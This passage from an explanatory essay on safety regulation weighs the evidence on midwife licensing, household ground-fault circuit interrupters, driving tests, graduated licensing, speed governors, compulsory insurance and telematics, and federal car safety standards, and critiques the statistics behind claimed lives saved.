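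Anderson and colleagues tested whether better hygiene might explain the fall by looking at deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth. Cleaner practice in general should have reduced these deaths too, but they showed no such link with the midwife laws. The researchers also used deaths from typhoid and some forms of tuberculosis to account for water and milk quality, and the result held when they allowed each state its own long-term trend.

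The estimate may still be somewhat high. Midwives attended about half of American births around 1900. If licensing affected only their patients, and those patients faced average risks, deaths among them would have had to fall by about 15% to produce the estimated effect. By 1935 midwives attended only 11 to 13% of births, so the same overall effect would require a fall of about 60% among their patients, which seems implausible. Most of the benefit probably came early, or the laws also helped in some other way.

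Midwives are a good test of licensing because one person usually had charge of a home birth, a fatal mistake soon showed, and many states went from no regulation to a licence. But a wiring fault can stay hidden for years, by which time several people may have worked on the same circuit, and electricians were already subject to wiring codes and inspections. A licence probably adds less for electricians, and researchers would find its effect harder to detect.

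### How the interrupter works

A fuse protects the wiring in a house but doesn't protect a person who touches a live wire. An American household circuit commonly carries up to 15 amperes before its fuse or circuit breaker cuts it off. By Ohm's law, the current through a person equals the voltage divided by the body's resistance. If someone with a resistance of 1,500 ohms touches a 120-volt wire while standing on a wet floor, the current is 120 ÷ 1,500 = 0.08 amperes. That can be enough to stop the heart from pumping, but it is about half a per cent of the current needed to blow the fuse.

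A GFCI measures the difference between the current flowing out along one wire and the current returning along the other. In a healthy circuit, the two are equal. Both wires pass through a small magnetic ring, where the effects of their opposite currents cancel out. If some current escapes through a person to the ground, less returns than went out. The difference produces a small voltage in a coil around the ring, and an electronic circuit opens a switch. An ordinary household GFCI trips at a difference of about five thousandths of an ampere, within a fraction of a second. The person may still feel a shock, as CPSC warned when it promoted the devices to householders.

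Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, invented the ground-fault interrupter in 1961. He had spent years measuring how much current volunteers could take through their hands and still let go of a wire. Above that level, the muscles clamp shut and the person can't let go. Nearly all the men could let go at nine thousandths of an ampere and nearly all the women at six, so an interrupter that trips at five thousandths cuts the power while most people could still free themselves.

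A GFCI doesn't help if someone touches both wires of a circuit and is otherwise insulated, because the current returns as normal and there is no leak to detect. A GFCI in a house also can't cut off an overhead power line in the street. Ladders, antennas and poles, which can touch such lines, accounted for 68 of the 445 deaths in Hanway and Siddiqui's count.

The user of a GFCI has to do almost nothing except test it. CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008) explained that a GFCI could fail and go on supplying power without protection. Owners could discover this only by pressing a test button, so in 2005 the regulator's staff had urged manufacturers to develop a model that tested itself and cut the power if it failed. Underwriters Laboratories has since made self-testing part of its standard, but older units remain installed.

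### The fall in deaths

The code extended the requirement gradually. The Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI) dates the rule for outdoor sockets to 1971, while CPSC gives 1973, probably because the 1971 edition allowed builders time to prepare. The code added bathrooms in 1975, garages in 1978, sockets near kitchen sinks in 1987, crawl spaces in 1990, all kitchen worktops in 1996 and the area around laundry sinks in 2005.

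Over the same period, electrocutions fell from an average of 1,101 a year in 1971 to 1980 to 246 a year in 2011 to 2020, according to ESFI. The population grew by about half in between, so the death rate fell further, from about 5.1 to 0.8 per million people, or by 85%.

| Year | Homes with GFCIs (millions) | All electrocutions | Electrocutions involving consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 13.0 | 1,224 | 562 |
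| 1985 | 28.3 | 810 | 340 |
| 1995 | 42.1 | 560 | 230 |
| 2005 | 58.2 | 394 | 90 |
| 2015 | 68.1 | 202 | 30 |
| 2020 | 74.5 | 249 | 40 |

The last column exaggerates the improvement. Deaths involving consumer products fell from 180 in 2001 to 60 in 2002, but all electrocutions fell only from 441 to 432. It is much more likely that the counting method changed than that deaths not involving consumer products rose by 111 in a year. The total is more reliable, though it includes deaths at work and from power lines.

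ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* makes the strongest claim for the device. It reports an 80% drop in electrocutions since the bathroom rule of 1975 and estimates that there would be 603% more electrocutions without GFCIs. ESFI is a non-profit foundation backed by the electrical industry. NEMA (2022), a publication of the American association of electrical manufacturers, repeated its figures while arguing against states that wanted to relax the rules. The industry's interest is a reason to check the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

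Starting from 1975 makes GFCIs look slightly more effective, because it was the worst year in a series that goes back to 1968. The 603% is much harder to defend. Applied to 249 deaths a year, it gives about 1,750, or 5.3 per million people, close to the 1970s rate. The estimate therefore amounts to attributing the whole decline in the death rate to GFCIs.

ESFI's own count of homes contradicts this. ESFI reports that 74.5 million homes have GFCIs and potentially 43 million don't, so about 63% have them. Suppose that every electrocution happens at home, that GFCIs never fail, and that protected homes would otherwise be as dangerous as the rest. Then all 249 deaths in 2020 happened in the unprotected 37% of homes, and GFCIs prevented about 430 deaths in the others. Without GFCIs, deaths would have been 173% higher, not 603%. The true figure must be lower still, because many electrocutions happen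 outside the home. CDC's *Preventing Electrocution of Construction Contract Workers* counts 82 deaths in construction in 2015, when ESFI's national total was 202.

A rough estimate is that GFCIs prevented about 200 deaths in 2020, compared with the upper limit of 430. CPSC believes, according to ESFI, that proper GFCI protection could prevent 47% of the electrocutions that still occur, which would be about 117 deaths in 2020. The estimate assumes that all of these deaths happened in the 43 million unprotected homes, and that the protected homes would have had deaths at the same rate without GFCIs. At the 1970s rate, there would have been about 1,680 electrocutions in 2020, 1,430 more than there were. GFCIs would explain about a seventh of that difference by this estimate, and less than a third at the upper limit. The true share may be smaller, because 47% looks high next to 40 deaths a year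 involving consumer products.

### What else made people safer

The timing also suggests other causes. Electrocutions fell by 45% between 1975 and 1990, but in 1990 only about a third of homes had GFCIs, and many of those homes had them in just a few places.

Products also changed during those years. Makers of power tools adopted double insulation, a second layer between the live parts and the user's hand, so that a single fault no longer made the casing live. From 1991 new hair dryers had a plug that cut the power if the dryer fell into water. This plug does much the same job as a GFCI, but it comes with the product and works in a house of any age. Some people had also died when antennas they were putting up for citizens band radio, a short-range service open to the public, touched power lines. Since 1983 a federal standard has required new home-station antennas of this type to be insulated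 against such contact. The end of the citizens band craze would also have reduced these deaths.

Work became safer too. CDC reports that electrocutions in construction fell from 134 in 2003 to 82 in 2015 and that the rate per worker fell by about 40%, though it says the recession may be partly responsible. ESFI's total fell by 46% over the same years. Construction is an imperfect comparison group because federal rules have required GFCIs or a programme of grounding checks at building sites since the 1970s. But safety rules introduced in the 1990s also reduced electricians' work on live circuits, a change that home GFCIs did not cause.

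Electrocutions involving consumer products stopped falling measurably once they were rare. Hanway and Siddiqui tested for a trend in the death rate from 2004 to 2013 and found none, though ESFI's count of homes with GFCIs grew by ten million. This is only weak evidence against the device, because with 40 to 100 deaths a year, random variation would hide a modest improvement.

CPSC was more careful than ESFI, writing on its 2008 page that GFCIs had "contributed significantly" to the fall in deaths and severe shocks. That is very probably right, because the device interrupts a current that would otherwise kill. The estimate of a seventh measures only what GFCIs add now that other products are safer. If drills and hair dryers were as dangerous as they were in 1970, GFCIs would be saving more people. As with Kahane's car devices, the credit each safeguard gets depends on which one the calculation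 removes first.

### How much the device needed the code

The number of protected homes has grown every year, but faster when builders were busy. ESFI's count grew by about 2 million in 2006, near the end of a building boom, and by less than 0.6 million in 2011, after the crash. ESFI may have calculated its figures partly from building statistics, which would produce this pattern on its own. But we would also expect the pattern if GFCIs mostly entered homes because builders had to install them.

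Older homes suggest how many owners add GFCIs without that requirement. According to ESFI, half of American homes predate the device, or about 59 million if its total is about 117 million. If all the newer homes have GFCIs, the 43 million homes without them must all be older ones. That leaves about 16 million older homes, or 27%, whose owners have added the device. Some of these owners had to, because the code can also apply when an electrician replaces a socket or rewires a room. So at most about a quarter of older homes have GFCIs because their owners chose to add them, after decades of publicity for a device that CPSC calls inexpensive. The figures are rounded and may not come from the same year, but the gap between old and new homes is large enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

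Owners had reasons to put off installing a GFCI. The CPSC advises anyone unfamiliar with wiring to have an electrician fit a GFCI socket, and tenants have to rely on their landlord or buy a portable one. The person who pays for the device may never benefit from it, since a fatal shock in any one house is very unlikely. A builder, by contrast, can add the device while the wiring is already open and include the cost in the price of the house.

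The code depends on people to apply it. New wiring normally has to pass an inspection before anyone lives in the house, which gives inspectors a chance to enforce the code. It also helps if electricians know the current rules, and most states require them to pass an exam on those rules to get a licence. Licensing may therefore have saved some lives by getting GFCIs installed properly, but neither the comparison of strict states nor the study of electricians' injuries could isolate this benefit. Higher wages for licensed electricians would also have made it more expensive to add GFCIs to older homes, though nobody has measured either effect.

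States can also leave out parts of the code. According to NEMA, the 2020 edition extended GFCI protection to the sockets for clothes dryers and electric cookers after several children had died. Some states then moved to drop the new requirement. CPSC cannot make states adopt the code, but it can propose changes to it, as it did for vending machines, and write to the local authorities that decide whether to use it.

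The code therefore accounts for most of the spread of GFCIs in new homes. It could require them only because Dalziel had already shown how to detect a leak of a few thousandths of an ampere and manufacturers could make the device cheaply enough for an ordinary bathroom. Before that, the code could require insulation and grounding, but there was no practical way to protect someone already touching a live wire.

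## Drivers: licences, tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance

An inspector can check a house's wiring once, before anyone moves in, but nobody can inspect every car journey, and a driver can make a fatal mistake on any of them. Governments therefore tried to influence how people drove, either beforehand, with licences and tests, or afterwards, with fines and insurance claims. Engineers could also limit a car's speed mechanically, and in 1923 Cincinnati voted on whether to require this.

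### Licences before tests

Massachusetts and Missouri became the first American states to require a driver's licence in 1903, and Britain introduced one the same year. Drivers didn't have to show any skill to get one. British post offices sold licences over the counter for five shillings, and the British government's *History of road safety, The Highway Code and the driving test* describes them as purely a means of identification. Legally these were licences, but they worked like registration. Henry Ford got his first licence in 1919, at the age of 56, when Michigan began to issue them, according to Nix (2016), in *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?*

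Driving tests spread slowly after Rhode Island introduced the first one for ordinary drivers in 1908. A federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), gives the dates for every state. By the end of 1930, 22 of the 48 states required a licence and only 13 examined drivers. Another 22 states began licensing between 1931 and 1939. Missouri issued licences for 49 years before it examined drivers. South Dakota was the last state to introduce either requirement, with a licence in 1954 and an examination in 1959.

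Some states began with people who drove for a living. Massachusetts examined chauffeurs from 1907 but other drivers only from 1920.

Deaths per mile fell by about four fifths between 1921, when six states examined drivers, and 1961, two years after the last state adopted a test. But roads and cars also changed a great deal over that period, and the rate rose between 1961 and 1966, when every state had a test. States adopted tests in different years, which would allow a better comparison, like the one Anderson and colleagues made for midwives. Where a state exempted existing drivers, though, the test would have taken decades to reach everyone on the road.

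### Britain's test of 1935

Britain exempted existing drivers when it made the driving test compulsory on 1 June 1935. Officially recorded road deaths fell by 11%, from 7,343 in 1934 to about 6,500 in 1935. (Autocar's *Celebrating 80 years of the driving test* gives 7,343 as the figure for 1935, probably by mistake.) A government announcement, *Driving test marks 80th anniversary*, credits the test with helping to save thousands of lives over eight decades, but includes no calculation.

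The driving test can't explain much of the fall in road deaths in 1935. Britain had about 1 million drivers in 1921 and 3 million in 1939, an average increase of roughly 110,000 a year. Even if twice that many people took up driving in 1935, only about one driver in twenty would have passed the test by December, and most of those would have been driving for just a few months. Making all of them perfectly safe would have prevented at most a few per cent of the year's deaths, unless beginners were several times as dangerous as other drivers.

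Several other measures came in at about the same time. The Road Traffic Act of 1934 introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, stronger penalties for reckless driving and compulsory rear reflectors for cyclists, according to Heritage Calling (2021). The official *Calendar of events affecting road safety and traffic* also lists the first pedestrian crossings and new rules on safety glass. The speed limit applied to every driver in town from the day it took effect, so it is a more likely cause of a sudden fall than a test for beginners.

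Even so, a speed limit doesn't guarantee slower traffic. Britain had abolished its 20 mph limit in 1930 because drivers universally ignored it and the court cases piled up. One way to separate the limit's effect from the test's would be to compare deaths in towns, where both applied, with deaths on open roads, where only the test did. But the crossings were probably mostly in towns too, so this comparison would still overstate the limit's effect.

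Death rates could also differ greatly between countries for reasons unrelated to driving tests. Britain had 7,343 deaths and 2.4 million vehicles, or about 3.1 deaths per thousand vehicles. The American figure for 1930 was about 1.2. Neither Britain nor most American states had a general test at that point.

### The DeKalb County trial

Around 1980 NHTSA paid for a trial of driver education in DeKalb County, Georgia. Researchers randomly assigned about 16,000 high-school students to a long driving course, a short one or none at school. Without random assignment, keen or careful teenagers might have been more likely to take lessons, and they might have had fewer crashes anyway.

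In the first six months after getting a licence, students from the long course had fewer crashes per driver. One reanalysis put the reduction at 13.1%. The benefit faded over the next year or two, and the course also led students to get their licences sooner. *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education* (Peck, 1996) reviewed the original results and the reanalyses, and concluded that the training had brought no safety benefit and had increased teenage accidents by encouraging earlier licences.

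Training can make each driver safer and still increase the total number of crashes if it leads more teenagers to drive. If a course cuts crashes per driver by 13.1%, a 15% increase in teenage drivers cancels the gain. The three-factor formula leaves this out because it treats the amount of driving as fixed.

Peck was right to stress the choice between counting crashes per licensed driver and counting crashes per student. The researchers randomised students, so only the count per student keeps the advantage of a randomised trial. If a course changes who gets a licence, the licensed drivers in each group may no longer be alike.

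The argument has continued for decades. *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations*, a later study from Nebraska, notes that analyses covering up to six years after the course reached conflicting results, and that critics questioned the control group. NHTSA's *A Fresh Look at the State of Driver Education in America* found that current courses prepare students well for the licence test, but called it unrealistic to expect them to reduce teenage crashes.

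More recent figures from Ohio look better for training. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people under 25 who first took the state's road test in 2018. Ohio required applicants under 18, but not older ones, to take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional lessons, practise for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for at least six months.

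Drivers licensed at 16 had 129.7 crashes per thousand in their first year, compared with 158.3 for those licensed at 17 and 179.9 for those licensed at 18. After adjusting for neighbourhood income, test performance and time with a permit, the rate for those licensed at 16 was still 19% lower than for those licensed at 18. Walshe and colleagues suggested that states reconsider training as a way to reduce crashes.

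The kind of person who gets a licence at each age seems to matter at least as much as the training, so we should be cautious about crediting the training for differences in crash rates. People in poorer neighbourhoods, for example, tend to get their licences later and have more crashes. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds faced the same rules, yet their rates differed by 28.6 crashes per thousand, more than the difference of 21.6 between 17 and 18, where the rules stopped applying. Drivers who got their licence between 21 and 24 were also exempt from training, and their rate was 130.5, almost the same as at 16.

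The Ohio data do show that the road test measures something relevant to safety. Each extra failed attempt before passing was associated with 8% more crashes in the first year. But the test delayed weak drivers far more often than it kept them off the road, since about 95% of applicants eventually got a licence, as did 99.7% of the 16-year-olds.

### Graduated licences

The main idea of graduated licensing, which American states began to adopt in 1996, is to delay full driving privileges. A teenager first drives under supervision, then alone with limits on night driving, young passengers or both, and finally gets a full licence. These limits keep beginners out of the most dangerous situations while they gain experience.

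*Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) analysed fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. It compared three-month periods when a state had graduated licensing with periods when a state did not, and adjusted for other influences. The results for the stronger programmes, which limited both night driving and passengers, were as follows.

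| Age of driver | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Change with a strong programme | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | 36.9 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
| 18 | 46.2 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | 44.0 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 | | −3% | −8% to +3% |

The fall in fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers is large and fairly certain, but most of it disappears once older teenagers are included. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the researchers counted weaker programmes as well and estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers since 1996, but 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. The increase at 18 would have cancelled about four fifths of the gain at 16.

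In *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, a doctoral thesis on the same period, Masten (2011) added up the effects at all four ages and calculated a net reduction of 544 drivers in fatal crashes over 12 years, or about 45 a year nationwide.

One explanation for the increase is that some teenagers wait until they are 18, when most states' restrictions no longer apply, and then start driving without any supervised practice. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports that some experts suspect this. The Ohio data fit this explanation, since people who got their licence at 18 had the highest first-year crash rate of any age group. Another possibility is that the restrictions work as intended at 16 but leave drivers with less experience of night driving and carrying passengers when they reach 18. If teenagers are waiting to avoid the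 restrictions, a state could apply them to beginners of any age.

Studies that look only at younger teenagers can't detect this problem. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that fatal crash rates among drivers aged 15 to 17 were 30% lower in states whose laws the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated good than in states whose laws it rated poor. The comparison didn't include 18-year-olds, among whom Masten, Foss and Marshall found an increase.

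Masten's thesis also compared the parts of the programmes. The versions associated with the largest net reductions included a minimum age of 16 for a learner's permit, nine to twelve months with that permit, a ban on driving alone after 11 pm and a limit of one teenage passenger. He found no such benefit from requiring a minimum number of supervised hours. This is plausible because a state can easily check an applicant's age and the permit's start date, but usually has to take a parent's word for the hours.

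### Renewing and withdrawing a licence

A licence can influence drivers long after the test because the authorities can use it to link a series of offences to one person, and can take it away. But suspension works best on people who mostly obey the law already. In the Connecticut crackdown, an unknown but probably large number of suspended drivers kept driving.

Licence renewal is a gentler check. In *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers*, Tefft (2014) used data from 46 US states from 1986 to 2011 and found that the rate of fatal crashes among drivers aged 85 and over was 31% lower where states required drivers to renew in person. Tefft compared changes among older drivers with changes among drivers aged 40 to 54 in the same states, which helps to rule out better roads or stricter drink-driving laws as the cause.

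It is less clear how the visit prevents crashes. A clerk might notice failing eyesight or confusion, or some people might give up driving rather than make the trip. In the second case, the rule saves lives partly by stopping some safe drivers from driving, a loss that crash statistics don't include.

### Cincinnati and the speed governor

Unlike these controls, which all leave the driver able to speed, a governor is a device that stops the engine from pushing the car past a set speed. In 1923, Cincinnati residents angry about the number of children killed by cars put a measure on the ballot that would have required a governor on every car in the city. The governors would have limited cars to 25 mph, according to *Traffic Fatalities* (Dawid, 2012).

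The physical case for speed governors was good. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 40 mph hits a pedestrian with about two and a half times the energy of the same car at 25 mph. A governor would also have worked on both careless and reckless drivers, if they left it in place.

Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the measure. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* recounts one opponent's warning that it would build a wall around the city and make Cincinnati "the butt of national ridicule". This objection had some merit, because visitors' cars would not have had governors. A state or national rule for manufacturers would have avoided the problem, but a city could not make one. Opponents also said that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill as fast as the wheels would turn. That was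 true on Cincinnati's hills, but governors could still have slowed cars on level streets.

The measure lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Cincinnati had 103 motor deaths that year and 201 in 1934. Traffic grew and no city had tried compulsory governors, so nobody can say how many of those deaths governors would have prevented.

The campaign was part of the motor industry's larger effort to change what people thought streets were for. Norton, in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, describes how Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his friends that bad publicity about casualties could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. Hayes wanted to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles. A slump in car sales in 1923 and 1924 gave the industry a commercial reason to worry. The industry paid for safety campaigns that taught pedestrians to look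 after themselves. The word "jaywalker" had once meant someone who got in the way of other walkers, but by the mid-1920s it meant someone who got in the way of cars.

This shifted much of the duty of care from drivers to pedestrians. Some of the advice was surely useful, since a child who looks before crossing is safer whoever is to blame for an accident. But it relied on millions of pedestrians taking active precautions, whereas the governor would have been a passive safeguard.

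Speed control has since returned in milder or narrower forms. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, so nearly all new cars there now have it. The system works out the local limit from road signs or a digital map. If the driver exceeds it, the system gives a warning or pushes the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot. The driver can override the system or switch it off until the car next starts.

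Some American states have chosen a stricter device for far fewer people. In 2025 Virginia passed a law, effective July 2026, that lets courts make some convicted speeders fit a limiter. Washington State passed a similar law that takes effect in 2029. A limiter works without the driver's cooperation, which helps with drivers who would ignore a suspension. It also lets people who depend on their cars keep getting to work, which removes one of the main reasons for evading a suspension. But it controls only one car, so an offender who borrows another can still speed.

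### Compulsory insurance

In 1927 Massachusetts became the first American state to require drivers to carry insurance, and Britain did the same in 1930. Most American states waited until the 1970s or later. The number with a mandate reached 22 in 1975 and 45 in 1997, and now only New Hampshire has none.

The main purpose of compulsory insurance was to pay victims. Drivers with no savings can't compensate the people they injure, and they have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily because they have little to lose in court. A mandate makes them pay at least part of the cost of the risk they create.

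Despite the insurance mandate, 33.4% of US drivers in 2023 had no insurance or too little, ten percentage points more than in 2017, according to the Insurance Research Council's *One in Three Drivers are Either Uninsured or Underinsured in the U.S* (2025).

Economists disagree about how compulsory insurance affects the number of crashes. It could make drivers more careful if premiums rise after an accident or a speeding ticket. But insured drivers no longer pay their victims' bills, which gives them less reason to be careful (moral hazard).

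Cohen and Dehejia tried to measure this in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003), a working paper published the next year in the Journal of Law and Economics. Using data on every state from 1970 to 1998, they compared each state with itself before and after its law changed, as Kleiner and Park did for electricians, and allowed for income, crime and other factors. They left out states and years with no-fault insurance, which limits the right to sue and could itself affect driving.

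On average, 12.9% of drivers were uninsured, and insurance mandates reduced that share by 2.4 percentage points. Checking for insurance when an owner registered a car reduced it by another 1.7 points, but checking after an accident had no significant effect. Registration is a better time to check because every car owner has to register, and the check happens before an accident.

The effect on deaths was harder to measure. A rise in dangerous driving might itself change how many people buy insurance, so simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would mislead. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the changes in insurance that the mandates caused. In its simplest form, it divides the change in deaths after a mandate by the change in the share of uninsured drivers. The result is valid only if mandates affect deaths solely by getting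 people insured.

By this method, each one-percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers was estimated to raise road deaths by about 2%, so a typical mandate would raise them by roughly 5%. No-fault limits on lawsuits were estimated to raise deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year nationally.

There are good reasons to doubt the 5%. When Cohen and Dehejia directly compared deaths before and after the mandates, their main estimate showed a small fall that was not statistically significant. Dividing that fall by the fall in uninsured drivers would suggest that uninsured drivers cause deaths, which is the opposite of their conclusion. The two estimates can point in different directions only if they cover different years or use different controls, which makes the finding fragile. The years probably did differ, because the data on deaths begin in 1970 and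 the data on uninsured drivers in 1976.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Suppose that 1% of drivers take out insurance because of a mandate, and that they previously caused 1% of road deaths. To raise total deaths by 2%, they would have to become three times as dangerous. If they had already been three times as dangerous as the average driver, they would still have to become two thirds more dangerous. Insured drivers still have a reason to be careful, because they risk their own lives in a crash.

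Cohen and Dehejia acknowledged that mandates might also make people who stayed uninsured drive more carefully to avoid the police, but argued that this would make their estimate too low. Other research is divided. They cite an earlier study that found no significant effect of mandates on deaths, and earlier studies of no-fault laws had found increases, decreases and no effect. But *On the Road Again* found that states which raised the minimum amount of cover between 1982 and 2006 tended to have higher death rates.

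*Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* (Jin, 2023) measures careless driving directly instead of inferring it from deaths. It uses phone sensors to detect when drivers for a ride-hailing company were holding their phones, in a sample of more than 10 million trips. Holding a phone made accidents more likely. But when state rule changes reduced the drivers' insurance cover, their phone use didn't detectably change. They also held their phones only slightly less in the rain, when phone use was riskier.

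Jin then texted a random group of the heaviest phone users, drawing attention to their behaviour and mentioning that passenger complaints could lead to suspension. Phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still 15% lower after a month. He concluded that many drivers don't think about the risk enough for insurance to affect how they drive.

That is evidence against strong moral hazard, though it doesn't refute Cohen and Dehejia. The company's drivers lost some cover for their own medical costs and for accidents with people who couldn't pay, but they kept almost unlimited cover for harm to other people throughout. Jin's study therefore can't show how they would have driven if they were liable for a stranger's injuries. Picking up a phone is also more of a habit than deciding to drive home drunk.

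### Paying drivers to be careful

An insurer can counter moral hazard by charging careful drivers less, but accidents are a poor guide to who is careful. In data from a large American insurer, the average customer made a liability claim about once in ten years. Most people therefore face the surcharge of 10 to 50% after a claim too rarely to learn much from it. Since the 2010s, insurers have offered discounts to customers who let a device or a phone app record how they drive.

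Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied one of the first large programmes, using records of more than a million of that insurer's customers. New customers could plug in a device for up to six months that recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and hard braking. Jin and Vasserman compared how each group's claims changed when the monitoring ended, because volunteers were already safer than average and simply comparing them with everyone else would have exaggerated the benefit. They found that drivers were about 30% safer while the device was in the car.

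This is good evidence that insurance can make people drive better. It also gives some support to the idea of moral hazard, because it means that under an ordinary policy these drivers had been taking less care than they could. But the effect on claims may differ from the effect on crashes, since drivers hoping for a discount might settle small accidents privately. Jin and Vasserman reduced this problem by looking at claims for harm to others, which are harder to hide.

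Randomised trials have found smaller changes. Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026) describes a national trial that imitated such a programme by giving drivers weekly feedback and up to $100 for safe driving over 12 weeks. Compared with a control group, speeding fell by up to 13%, and hard braking and rapid acceleration by up to 25%. The improvement lasted throughout the six weeks of follow-up.

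Phone use did not fall, perhaps because the app graded most drivers A on it even though they were handling their phones 6% of the time. In another trial, with 2,020 insurance customers, combining money with comparisons to other drivers reduced phone use by 15 to 21%, according to *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*.

The Penn researchers estimate that enrolling every American driver would prevent 300,000 crashes a year, or about 5% of the total. That assumes people who have so far refused would respond as well as volunteers did. The trials were also too small to measure an effect on crashes, let alone deaths. Jin estimates that detecting a difference in accidents would take tens of millions of trips.

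Only about one American driver in four has joined such a programme. Jin and Vasserman estimated that the average customer disliked monitoring enough to want $93 in compensation. The savings are also uncertain. *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance* (DeLong, 2025) cites a Maryland report which found that most monitored drivers in the state did not save money.

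Insurers have a limited incentive to do more to prevent crashes. Jin notes that American car insurers paid $196 billion in claims in 2011, while accidents cost more than $1 trillion in total. The gap exists partly because states require so little cover, with minimums of $25,000 to $100,000 compared with £1 million in Britain. When an insurer prevents a serious crash, most of the benefit goes to people who would have borne the loss themselves. An insurer that considers only its own claims will therefore spend less on prevention than the crashes would justify.

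## Cars: federal design standards and the seat belt

Governments and insurers used licences, fines and insurance premiums to try to make people drive better. In the 1940s a few American researchers instead studied what injures people during a crash. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an aeroplane crash as a trainee pilot in 1917, studied people who had lived through falls from great heights. He concluded that survival depended largely on how the body came to a stop, so designers could make crashes less deadly. His group at Cornell University later collected police and medical records of car crashes.

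Being thrown from a car in a crash makes death nearly four times as likely, according to Kahane, because hitting the ground does more harm than hitting the inside of the car, and the car may roll onto the person. Crash research disproved the common belief that people were lucky to be thrown clear. In one research file, a door came open in 43% of the crashes of cars built before 1956. Manufacturers strengthened their latches and hinges, and the figure was 12% for cars of the 1967 and 1968 model years.

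The industry still blamed road deaths mainly on drivers. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked this view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which criticised the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair and accused carmakers of failing to use what they already knew about surviving crashes. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised at a Senate hearing. The scandal brought Nader's cause wide publicity. That summer Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a vote against it, and President Johnson signed it in September. William Haddon, the physician who favoured protection that needs no effort from the user, became the first head of the new safety agency, which later became NHTSA.

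### How a federal standard works

The Act regulates manufacturers, not drivers. A federal standard sets a minimum performance in objective terms and leaves the design to the manufacturer. For example, two standards cover the steering column, which in older cars was a rigid shaft that a frontal crash could push into the driver's chest. In the test for one standard, a block shaped like an adult's torso hits the steering assembly at 22 feet per second (15 mph), and the force on the block may not exceed 2,500 pounds. The other standard lets the column move back no more than five inches when the car hits a barrier at 30 mph. Manufacturers developed about five kinds of collapsible column, and Kahane reports that none was significantly better than the others in real crashes.

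Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. European governments approve a model before it goes on sale, but NHTSA instead buys and tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall. The 1966 Act made manufacturers tell owners about safety defects, and a 1974 amendment made them pay for the repair. This system works partly because NHTSA has only a few companies to watch, all easy to find and able to pay, whereas a licensing authority has to deal with every driver.

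The first standards took effect on 1 January 1968, less than sixteen months after Johnson signed the Act. The agency could move so quickly because engineers had already written many of the rules. The door-lock standard, for instance, essentially adopted two Society of Automotive Engineers standards, which were model codes like the National Electrical Code.

A performance standard may not protect people if its test leaves out important crash conditions. One early standard required locks on the folding front seats of two-door cars, to keep the seat back from swinging forward in a crash. The lock had to withstand 20 times the weight of the seat back, but the test did not account for a passenger behind it. In later trials at 26.5 mph, Kahane writes, an adult-sized dummy in the back seat broke the lock or tore the front seat off its track every time. Crash data showed no benefit either, and NHTSA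 concluded that the locks had no measurable effect on deaths or injuries.

### Counting deaths that did not happen

Kahane estimates that safety devices in cars and light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs) saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The yearly figure rose from 115 in 1960, when few people used lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012. Seat belts account for more than half the total.

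| Safeguard | Lives saved in 2012 | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 15,485 | 329,715 | Fasten them on every trip |
| Frontal airbags | 2,930 | 42,856 | Nothing |
| Collapsible steering columns | 2,407 | 79,989 | Nothing |
| Side-impact protection | 1,512 | 32,288 | Nothing |
| Electronic stability control | 1,362 | 6,169 | Nothing |
| Padding and safer instrument panels | 1,350 | 34,477 | Nothing |
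| Stronger door locks | 1,127 | 42,135 | Nothing |

Kahane works backwards from recorded deaths, because nobody can identify the people whom safety devices saved. Suppose 1,000 drivers would die in frontal collisions with other vehicles if they drove 1960 cars without belts. Collapsible steering columns prevent 12.1% of these deaths, leaving 879. If everyone wears belts, they prevent 42% of the remaining deaths, leaving 510. Airbags prevent 25.3% of those, leaving 381. The official records contain only these 381 deaths, and Kahane reverses the calculation to infer that the three devices saved 619 other drivers.

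He removes the newest device first, so he credits airbags with 129 of those lives. If he removed airbags last, and they worked equally well in an old car with an unbelted driver, he would credit them with 253. His figure for belts in 2012 is higher than NHTSA's official figure of 12,174 for the same reason. The official figure is the number of extra people who would have died in the cars then on the road if nobody had buckled up.

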